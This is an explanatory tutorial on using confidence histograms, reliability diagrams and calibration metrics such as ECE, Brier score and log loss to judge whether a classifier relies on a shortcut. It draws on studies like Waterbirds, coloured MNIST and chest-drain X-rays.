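# Reading confidence histograms to judge whether a classifier has learned a shortcut

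## Confidence, calibration and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs into species or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and two plots summarise those probabilities over a test set. A confidence histogram counts how many answers came with each level of probability. A reliability diagram compares the probabilities with how often the answers were right. Practitioners use the two plots to check whether they can trust a model's probabilities. The plots also seem like an easy way to check whether a model relies on a shortcut, which is a cue that merely tends to accompany the right class, such as grass in photographs of cows.

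### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural network outputs raw numbers called scores, or logits, which can be of any size, positive or negative. With two classes one score z is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into the probability of the positive class:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With two classes, the sigmoid function converts a score of 0 to 0.5, a score of 2 to 0.88, and a score of −3 to 0.05. With more classes, the classifier produces one score per class. The softmax function raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

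Confidence is the probability a classifier gives to the class it predicts, here 0.67 for cat. With two classes, a score of −3 means the classifier predicts "negative" with confidence 0.95. The lowest possible confidence is 0.5 with two classes and 0.01 with a hundred, which matters when comparing histograms from different tasks.

Multiplying the three scores by three gives 6, 3 and 0, which softmax turns into roughly 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00. The prediction is still cat, but the confidence changes. Applying the same scaling to every input would leave every prediction, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. Whether the classifier is right 95 times in 100 when its confidence is 0.95 has to be checked on data, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

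### Calibration

That fact is calibration. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a classifier is calibrated if it is right in a share p of the cases to which it gives confidence p, for every p. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. With Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted one and P̂ for the confidence:

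P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for all p between 0 and 1

A weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who says rain is certain, but is right only seven times in ten, is overconfident. A quiz player who feels 60% sure of her answers, but gets nine in ten right, is underconfident. The gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is +0.3 for the overconfident forecaster and −0.3 for the quiz player.

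A model can be miscalibrated even if the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy is zero over a whole test set. Suppose a model answers half the test set with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.7. Its mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.75, but it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

Calibration also depends on both the model and the population of cases, because the probability in the definition is taken over a particular distribution of inputs and labels. A weather forecaster who is well calibrated in Bergen may be poorly calibrated in Cairo while using the same methods.

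### The two plots

A figure on the first page of Guo and colleagues' paper made the pair of plots familiar. It compares two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small colour photographs with 100 classes and 10,000 test images. One is LeNet, a 5-layer network designed in 1998, and the other is a 110-layer ResNet, a design that was about a year old at the time.

Both rows show confidence on the horizontal axis, divided into ranges called bins. In the top row, the confidence histograms, each bar's height is the share of predictions in that bin. LeNet's mean confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's was well above its accuracy. In the bottom row, the reliability diagrams, each bar's height is the accuracy within that bin. A calibrated model's bars follow the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. LeNet's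 bars roughly followed the diagonal, and the ResNet's fell below it.

Surprisingly, the more accurate classifier was worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that the ResNet misclassified 27.83% of the test images, against 44.92% for LeNet, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet. ECE is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. The paper links the excess confidence to larger networks and lighter regularisation, not to shortcuts.

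Each plot omits something the other shows. The histogram alone doesn't show whether predictions are correct, so a thousand predictions near 0.95 could come from an excellent model or a useless one. This is why people often mark the accuracy on it. The reliability diagram omits the number of cases in each bar, so, as Guo and colleagues warn, readers can't tell from it how many predictions are calibrated. A bar with a large gap between confidence and accuracy can represent fewer excess errors than a bar with a small gap. In a test set of 10,000, for example, a bar at 0.55 confidence with 0.30 accuracy represents only five more errors than the confidence implies if it contains 20 cases, while a bar at 0.95 confidence with 0.90 accuracy represents 450 more if it contains 9,000.

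The 2017 result is best read as a finding about the networks of its time. Guo and colleagues contrasted it with a 2005 study that found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and found them underconfident on familiar data. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older design, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. The more accurate model again had the larger calibration error, but this time the error was underconfidence. So there is no fixed normal level of overconfidence to compare a suspicious plot with.

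### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A genuine feature has the same relation to the label across settings.

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, usually treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set of a large public X-ray collection. A network can score well on that test set by detecting the drain. But patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, and the patients who most need an alert are those without a drain. The network the researchers examined did much worse on these patients.

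In the other standard case, a classifier identifies an animal by its background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

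Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish between world-induced and sampling-induced shortcuts in data. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the link between waterbirds and water backgrounds is world-induced and would appear even in a perfectly representative sample. If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and bird type would be sampling-induced and exist only in that dataset.

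A model does not necessarily use such a cue when it is present. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured the handwritten digits of the MNIST benchmark so that colour and digit went together in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit was right on 50.34% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.41% for a network trained on data without the link. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut, it reached 99.97%. The link in the data was just as strong, but colour is easier to learn than shape, so the network did not need to rely on the digit.

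A classifier can favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label more reliably. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues generated images with two coloured objects and controlled how well each object predicted the label. When one object took up more of the image, a standard network relied on it too heavily, even where the smaller object was the better predictor. The researchers call a feature's ease of extraction its availability, and distinguish this from its predictivity, or how well it predicts the label.

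### Aligned and conflicting examples, and three kinds of test data

Nam and colleagues also divide examples into aligned ones, where the shortcut points to the true label, and conflicting ones, where it points to a wrong label. A gull over the sea and a collapsed lung with a drain are aligned, while a gull in a bamboo forest and a collapsed lung with no drain yet are conflicting.

Test sets differ in how often the shortcut agrees with the label. In matched test data, the two agree as often as in training, which is what a random split of one dataset produces. In balanced test data, the shortcut carries no information about the label. Nam and colleagues balance their test data by including equally many images of every combination of digit and colour, and Sagawa and colleagues by placing each type of bird equally often on land and on water. Half of the bird images are then aligned, but only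 one in ten of the digit images, because there are ten digits and ten colours. In reversed test data, the shortcut mostly points to the wrong label.

A two-class version of coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced, shows how much hangs on the choice. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the images are red or green. As *Fishr* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, describes the set-up, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so that even perfect reading of the digits gives only 75%. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. The accuracy of each rule follows by arithmetic:

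| Test data | Going by colour | Going by digit shape |
|---|---|---|
| Matched (average of the two training sets) | 85% | 75% |
| Balanced | 50% | 75% |
| Reversed | 10% | 75% |

On matched data the shortcut is the more accurate rule, so a developer who chose models by their score there would choose the one that relies on colour. Ordinary training also favours the shortcut. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, it produced a network with high accuracy on the training sets and below-chance accuracy on the set where the link between colour and label was reversed.

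### Why this is not overfitting

Shortcuts and overfitting cause models to fail on different data, although people often treat shortcuts as a form of overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its particular training examples, so it fails on new examples of the same kind. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on those new examples but fails when the setting changes.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy task, telling stars from moons, to illustrate how shortcut learning differs from overfitting. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the task and did well on new images with the same layout, so by the usual test it had not overfitted. When the shapes could appear in any corner, its accuracy fell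 to chance. At least three rules fit the original images equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A randomly held-out test set, the standard guard against overfitting, can't distinguish these rules however large it is, because the same shortcut works in both the training and test images.

A large network can learn a shortcut and also memorise the training examples that conflict with it. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% with the groups weighted as in training, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network plausibly used the background for most images and memorised the few exceptions. High accuracy on conflicting *training* examples is therefore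 no evidence that a model has learned the genuine feature.

### The intuition about confidence

Many researchers expect a model that relies on a shortcut to be overconfident. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes this as a general tendency of models trained on biased data, because a shortcut is an easier rule and lets the network reach high confidence more easily. The training losses reported by Nam and colleagues fit this account. The loss on aligned examples fell quickly to near zero, which means that the network was already giving their labels a probability close to one, while the loss on conflicting examples at first rose. Researchers also expect the model to stay confident when the cue becomes misleading. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware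 Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies vehicles by image noise instead of shape, and is confidently wrong once the noise changes.

If learning a shortcut makes a classifier overconfident, its confidence histogram would be crowded against the right edge, and the bars of its reliability diagram would fall below the diagonal. The weaker version of this claim covers only examples where the shortcut conflicts with the correct label. In the stronger version, the overconfidence also appears on an ordinary test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data, which is often the only test set a developer has.

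In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to language models that reason in steps before they answer. They gave the models maths problems with the answer leaked in the prompt, in one version as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They counted a response as shortcut reasoning if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. After each step, they measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible answers. The probabilities tended to concentrate early in shortcut responses and gradually in the others. With the professor's hint, a score based on this pattern ranked a random shortcut response above a random faithful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A histogram of final confidences would not show this pattern, because it does not record when the model became confident.

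## Drawing the plots and computing the calibration error

A well-calibrated model can look badly miscalibrated if the plot uses too few cases or pairs the wrong quantities. To make the plots, the developer runs the model on held-out data, records each prediction's confidence and whether it was correct, sorts the predictions into bins, plots the bins with error bars, and computes a few summary numbers.

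### Choosing data and recording predictions

The developer must not have used the test examples to train the model or to adjust its confidences afterwards. In *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023), Vasilev and D'yakonov point out that a model's outputs on its training data are distributed differently from its outputs on new data. The same caution applies to examples used to fit temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number. A random split of the original dataset meets these conditions, but it gives only matched test data.

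For each example, it is best to save the true label and the probability of every class, which together give the predicted class, its confidence and whether it was correct. Background information such as the hospital, scanner or type of scene is also worth saving, because comparisons between groups depend on it.

Getting a confidence from a language model that picks among answer options takes an extra step, because the model computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The usual method is to prompt it with a question and lettered options, read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D where the answer belongs, and divide each by their sum. For example, if the four probabilities are 0.42, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.02, dividing by their sum of 0.70 gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, so the model answers A with confidence 0.60. Without the division, its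 confidence would appear to be 0.42, only because some of the probability went to tokens that aren't options.

Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Stated confidence and token probability are different quantities and their values can differ, so they should have separate histograms.

### Binning and plotting

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so nobody can measure a model's accuracy at a confidence of, say, 0.8317. Binning gets around this by grouping predictions with similar confidences. For a bin B containing |B| predictions:

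acc(B) = (number of correct predictions in B) / |B|

conf(B) = (sum of the confidences in B) / |B|

The confidence histogram plots |B|/n for each bin B, where n is the total number of predictions. The reliability diagram plots acc(B) against conf(B). The table gives a made-up example with 1,000 predictions on a two-class task.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Standard error of accuracy |
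|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.049 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.66 | −0.01 | 0.047 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.037 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.76 | +0.09 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 0.97 | 0.88 | +0.09 | 0.015 |

Many plots place each point at the centre of its bin. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing it at the bin's mean confidence instead, because predictions often cluster near one end of a bin. The top bin here is centred at 0.95 but has a mean confidence of 0.97, so a point at the centre would show a gap of 0.07 instead of the actual 0.09.

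### Error bars

The accuracy in a bin is an estimate from a limited number of cases. If a bin has n cases and accuracy a, the binomial standard error is:

SE = √( a(1 − a) / n )

The standard error of a bin's accuracy is about 0.05 for 100 cases with accuracy 0.58. The first two bins deviate by 0.03 and 0.01, both less than that, so the apparent underconfidence at the low end can't be distinguished from noise. The third bin's accuracy is 1.3 standard errors from its mean confidence, which is weak evidence of miscalibration at most. The last bin deviates by 0.09, about six times its standard error of 0.015, which chance doesn't plausibly explain. The confidences in that bin imply 13 or 14 errors, but the model made 54.

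Unlike these error bars, which are drawn around the measured accuracy, consistency bars are drawn around the diagonal and show how far a perfectly calibrated model would stray from it by chance. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, compute them by resampling. They draw a new set of predictions from the recorded ones, with replacement, and simulate whether each is correct, using its confidence as the probability. After a thousand repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles in each bin mark the range to expect from a calibrated model.

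For the top bin of the example, a normal approximation puts this range at roughly 0.96 to 0.98, far above the observed 0.88. For the first bin, it is about 0.47 to 0.63, which includes the observed 0.58. With ten bins and 90% bars, about one bin should fall outside its bar even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so a single bin outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration.

Both kinds of bar assume that the cases are independent. Ten X-rays of one patient carry less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients, so when the data include several X-rays per patient, it is safer to resample whole patients.

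### Summary numbers

In this notation, the expected calibration error is:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|

In the example, the five bins contribute 0.003, 0.001, 0.0075, 0.018 and 0.0405, for a total of 0.070, and more than half of that comes from the top bin. The absolute value removes the sign, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

The signed gap keeps the direction:

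gap = Σ (|B| / n) · (conf(B) − acc(B)) = mean confidence − accuracy

The signed value here is 0.839 − 0.777 = 0.062, with a standard error of about 0.013. It doesn't depend on the choice of bins, because the bin terms add up to the overall difference. Opposite errors cancel, so, as Lane notes, a signed value smaller in magnitude than the ECE means that overconfidence and underconfidence are mixed. In this example, the difference between 0.062 and the ECE of 0.070 comes entirely from the two low bins whose deviations are noise, so it isn't evidence of a real mixture.

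Readers should check which sign a paper uses. Lane defines the signed error as accuracy minus confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Vasilev and D'yakonov call a bin underconfident when its mean confidence is above the observed frequency, which reverses the usual meaning.

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = max |acc(B) − conf(B)|

In the example, the maximum calibration error (MCE) is 0.09. MCE is useful when the worst-calibrated confidence range matters most, but it ignores how many predictions fall in that range. If a bin held only three predictions, all wrong and each with confidence 0.55, MCE would rise to 0.55. *h-calibration* (2025) leaves MCE out of its evaluation for this reason.

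The Brier score and log loss need no bins. For two classes, with p the probability of the positive class and y equal to 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, the Brier score is:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

With more classes, the squared differences are summed over all of them, and some authors then divide by the number of classes. Log loss uses only the probability that the model gave to the true class:

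log loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(true class)

Both scores reward accuracy as well as calibration, whereas ECE measures only calibration. Suppose 60% of cases are positive. A model that gives every case a probability of 0.6 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, but it can't tell cases apart. Another model gives each case either 0.97 or 0.03, and each of its two answers is right 90% of the time. It has a worse ECE, 0.07, but a much better Brier score, 0.095.

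A model with a low Brier score can therefore still be miscalibrated. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, split the score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when calibrated probabilities replace the originals, discrimination is how much better those calibrated probabilities score than a constant forecast, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score. The second model's score is 0.005 − 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.095, of which miscalibration contributes only 0.005. This split also doesn't capture grouping loss, the error from giving the same confidence to cases with different true probabilities.

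Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A probability of 0.001 for the true class adds 6.9 to the sum, and a probability of zero makes the score infinite, so a few wrongly labelled test examples can dominate the result. A model can also have a good log loss and still be miscalibrated. When Vaicenavicius and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST from five random starting points, their test fairly consistently rejected the hypothesis that the models with the best log loss were perfectly calibrated.

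### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins have the same edges for every model, which makes plots easy to compare. But modern classifiers make most predictions with confidence near 1, so one bin may hold nearly all the cases while others hold few or none. With four answer options, confidence cannot fall below 0.25, so the lowest bins on a scale from 0 to 1 stay empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-count bins on a four-option task for this reason.

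Equal-count bins come from sorting the predictions by confidence and cutting the list into groups of equal size. In the example, ten such bins would hold 100 predictions each, and four or five of them would cover the crowded top range. The plot would then show whether the excess errors occur at 0.92 or at 0.99. But a bin at the sparse end may cover a wide range of confidence and hide variation within it.

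The choice of binning scheme often makes little difference. *KAISEN* (2026) compared the two schemes on 1,248 patient-group results from clinical risk models, using ten bins for both. The rankings by ECE were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.96. The ECE values differed by 0.010 on average and by 0.069 at most.

The choice of scheme matters more when confidences cluster on a few values, as they do when language models state their own confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the two schemes produced ECE values that differed by up to 0.037 for the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 20, the difference was typically below 0.01.

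Using fewer bins can hide errors, while using more makes the estimate noisier. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.91 and accuracy 0.99, while the other half have confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.91. The bin's gap is zero, although every prediction in it is miscalibrated by 0.08. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only reduce the apparent error. With limited data, extra bins leave fewer cases in each. In the paper's analysis, signal strength is proportional to one over the square root of the number of bins, so quadrupling the bins halves the signal.

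No number of bins is best for every dataset, but several results give a rough range. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, and many later papers did the same. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times the data would justify twice the bins. Lane reports an experiment in which cross-validation selected 14 bins for 5,000 cases.

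With small samples, adding or removing one bin can change the diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got drastically different diagrams. They also found that equal-count bins can be unstable, typically when many forecasts share a value at the edge of a bin. A simple safeguard is to redraw the diagram with different numbers of bins and disregard any feature that appears in only one version.

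### Top-label or per-class calibration

The plots so far check top-label calibration, which uses only the probability of the predicted class. Per-class calibration checks the probability of every class. It requires a separate diagram for each class, with that class as positive and all others as negative. The per-class ECE is the average of the ECE values from these diagrams.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example in which the two disagree. A classifier with three classes makes only two kinds of prediction, equally often:

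| Class | First case: predicted | First case: true | Second case: predicted | Second case: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The confidence is always 0.6. The predicted class is correct 70% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or 60% overall, so the top-label plot shows perfect calibration. But every class probability is wrong by 0.1 or 0.2, and the per-class ECE is 0.13.

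Top-label calibration is the practical choice for a task with a thousand classes, because a thousand diagrams are too many to inspect. With a few classes, per-class plots are worth the effort, especially if the suspected shortcut is tied to one class. For example, a model that relies on chest drains might be overconfident only when it predicts a collapsed lung.

The difference can also matter with two classes. The definitions aren't equivalent for a plot that pools both predicted classes, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe them as equivalent for binary tasks. Suppose a model always has confidence 0.8, and is right 90% of the time when it predicts "positive" and 70% when it predicts "negative". If it makes both predictions equally often, its overall accuracy is 80% and the pooled plot shows no error.

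### Positive-class probability or confidence

Vasilev and D'yakonov present two correct ways to draw a reliability diagram for a two-class task. One plots the share of cases that are actually positive against the predicted probability of the positive class, which runs from 0 to 1. The other plots accuracy against confidence in the predicted class, which runs from 0.5 to 1.

The positive-class version separates positive from negative predictions, so it would show the error in the last example. The confidence version is simpler and matches the plots for tasks with more classes. An overconfident model's points lie below the diagonal throughout the confidence version, but in the positive-class version they lie below it on the right and above it on the left, where positives are more common than the model predicts.

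Comparing positive-class probability with accuracy is a serious mistake. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give half the cases a positive probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Because it is calibrated, 90% of the first half and 10% of the second half are positive. The model predicts "negative" for the second half and is right 90% of the time. The plot therefore shows an accuracy of 0.9 at a probability of 0.1, an apparent error of 0.8. The computed ECE is 0.40, when the true value is zero.

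For a calibrated model, this mistake produces a V shape, with accuracy falling from 1 at the left edge to 0.5 in the middle and rising again to 1. The false error is even larger when positives are rare. If 5% of patients have a disease and the model is calibrated, its mean predicted probability of disease is 0.05 and its accuracy is at least 0.95 at the usual threshold of 0.5. Comparing these two numbers makes the model look extremely underconfident.

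The opposite mistake, comparing confidence with the share of positives, makes a classifier look overconfident when it isn't. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, every prediction has confidence 0.9 but only half the cases are positive, so there appears to be a gap of +0.40. Someone looking for a shortcut could easily mistake this for the overconfidence they expected to find.

### Bias in small samples

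Even a correctly computed ECE tends to be too high when the test set is small. Chance moves each bin's accuracy a little above or below its mean confidence, and every deviation adds to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model with the same bin counts and mean confidences as the five-bin example would have an average ECE of about 0.019. With 200 cases instead of 1,000, the average would be about 0.04, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.006.

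In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. They fitted the simulations to the outputs of real image classifiers and found that the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Equal-count bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins.

They also asked how much data it takes to detect miscalibration, allowing a 5% false alarm rate. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. These simulations spread predictions evenly between 0 and 1 and measured error with squared deviations, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for other models.

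The bias makes raw ECE values a poor basis for comparing models or groups. A group of 200 images may have a higher ECE than a group of 10,000 only because it is smaller. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) warn in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that models tested on the same number of cases can also have different biases. The signed gap doesn't have this bias, because chance deviations in opposite directions cancel out on average, so it is the better number to compare first between groups of different sizes.

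One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. The debiased estimator of Kumar and colleagues simulates each bin's accuracy many times, drawing from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, with the bin's standard error as its standard deviation. It recomputes the ECE for each set of draws, and the estimated bias is the average of these values minus the original ECE. In the five-bin example the estimated bias is about 0.005, so subtracting it lowers the ECE from 0.070 to 0.065.

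Roelofs and colleagues propose a different estimator, which increases the number of equal-count bins until accuracy no longer rises steadily from bin to bin, then uses the last number before that happened. It was less biased than the debiased estimator for realistic, miscalibrated models, but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated ones. Either is preferable to the standard ECE with equal-width bins.

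Consistency resampling can also test the ECE as a whole. One computes the ECE of each simulated dataset and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed ECE. If this happens in 30% of the simulations, the observed ECE is consistent with perfect calibration, even if it looks large.

Other methods replace the bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, draw a smooth curve in which the estimate at each confidence is a weighted average of all outcomes, with the nearest predictions weighted most. Smoothing avoids the sudden jumps that occur when a tiny change in confidence moves a prediction into another bin. Their software, relplot, chooses the amount of smoothing automatically and adds bootstrap intervals, which come from repeating the calculation on resampled data. In one of their examples, the binned ECE is 0.161 and the smoothed version is 0.138, with an uncertainty of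 0.016.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the predicted probability rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by predicted probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the later one has a lower share of positives. It stops when the shares no longer fall. The data determine the number of bins and their edges, so there are no settings to choose.

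Isotonic regression assumes that positives become more frequent as predictions rise, which is reasonable on data like the training set. Roelofs and colleagues, whose estimator relies on the same assumption, explicitly set aside differences between datasets. On data where a shortcut has stopped working, the true curve may fall as confidence rises. If the misleading cue pushes conflicting examples to very high confidence, accuracy could be lower at 0.98 than at 0.80. Isotonic regression would flatten that dip into a horizontal line, so on such data a binned or kernel-smoothed diagram should accompany it.

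## Other causes of overconfidence and underconfidence

A gap too large to be chance means that the model's confidence is wrong, but models that haven't learned a shortcut have such gaps too. The gap may come from how the developer trained the model, from a later adjustment to its confidences, or from test data that differ from the training data in ways that look harmless. Most of these causes are simple to check for, and it makes sense to do so before looking for a shortcut.

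### Overfitting the log loss

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, which can keep falling after a network classifies every training example correctly. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a score of 2, which means a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Doubling the score raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. As long as the network makes no training errors, larger scores reduce the training loss, so training keeps increasing them.

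On new examples, some answers are wrong, and larger scores increase the loss on those answers. If the true class has a score of −2, doubling the score raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. Doubling lowers the loss by 0.11 on each correct answer and raises it by 1.89 on each wrong one, so in this example it reduces the average loss only if fewer than about 5% of the answers are wrong.

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and lowered the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The error and log loss on test images both dropped immediately. The test log loss then rose again while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities became less trustworthy even as its accuracy improved. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), and kept reducing it well beyond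 the setting that gave the best accuracy.

One can check for this kind of overfitting by drawing the same two plots for the training set and comparing them with the held-out plots. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 images for 100 epochs, and drew reliability diagrams during training. Early on, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although the test error was above 20%. The test confidences then moved to 0.9 and above, and most ended up in the top bin. By the end, the training ECE was close to zero and the test ECE was close to the test error, as expected, because a network that gives every answer with confidence 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate.

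Carrell and colleagues found that, across several architectures, the difference between test and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test and training error. They present this as an empirical regularity with exceptions, but it helps estimate how much miscalibration overfitting could explain. Suppose a network classifies 100% of its training images and 88% of held-out images correctly, and its training ECE is near zero. Overfitting could then account for a held-out ECE of up to 0.12. If the two accuracies were 90% and 89%, overfitting could account for only about 0.01, and an ECE of 0.10 would need another explanation.

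Training on more data also helps check whether overconfidence comes from overfitting. When Carrell and colleagues gave a network fresh images in every epoch, so that it had nothing to memorise, its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05. But evidence of overfitting doesn't rule out a shortcut. The Waterbirds network that apparently memorised its few waterbirds on land also used a shortcut.

How the developer chose the final version of the model also affects its confidence. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits log loss into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how poorly a model's outputs separate the classes after its confidences are corrected. The two errors are lowest at different epochs, and in image networks calibration error usually reaches its minimum first. The paper therefore recommends training until refinement error is lowest and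 then correcting the confidences. Before that correction, a model trained this way will often be overconfident because of when training stopped, not because of a problem in the data.

Large models trained on each example only once are often roughly calibrated. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset, which brings back the risk of overfitting, as Berta and colleagues point out.

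### Reinforcement learning in language models

Developers can fine-tune a language model for multiple-choice decisions in two common ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on labelled answers to minimise log loss. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward does not depend on confidence, so a right answer given with confidence 0.6 gets the same reward as one given with confidence 0.99.

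Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two methods on three sizes of the Qwen3 model, with 500 training examples for each task. Confidence was the probability of the token that states the answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they got these results (accuracy / ECE, both in %):

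| Model size (parameters) | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| 4 billion | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| 8 billion | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |

Reinforcement learning appears to improve calibration a little, but the histograms hardly changed, and most answers still had a confidence near 1. At such confidences, the expected calibration error (ECE) is close to the error rate, so it falls whenever accuracy rises.

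The starting models produced almost no moderately confident answers for reinforcement learning to reward. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each CommonsenseQA training question, at least 97% of the answers had a confidence above 0.99, whether they were right or wrong.

A second experiment suggests why. Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a confidence close to 1. The probability of the answer token apparently measures how clearly the preceding text implies an answer, and is a poor indicator of whether the answer is correct. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from the reasoning itself, because the supervised models learned to answer directly and the others reasoned first. The experiments cover only one model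 family, up to 8 billion parameters.

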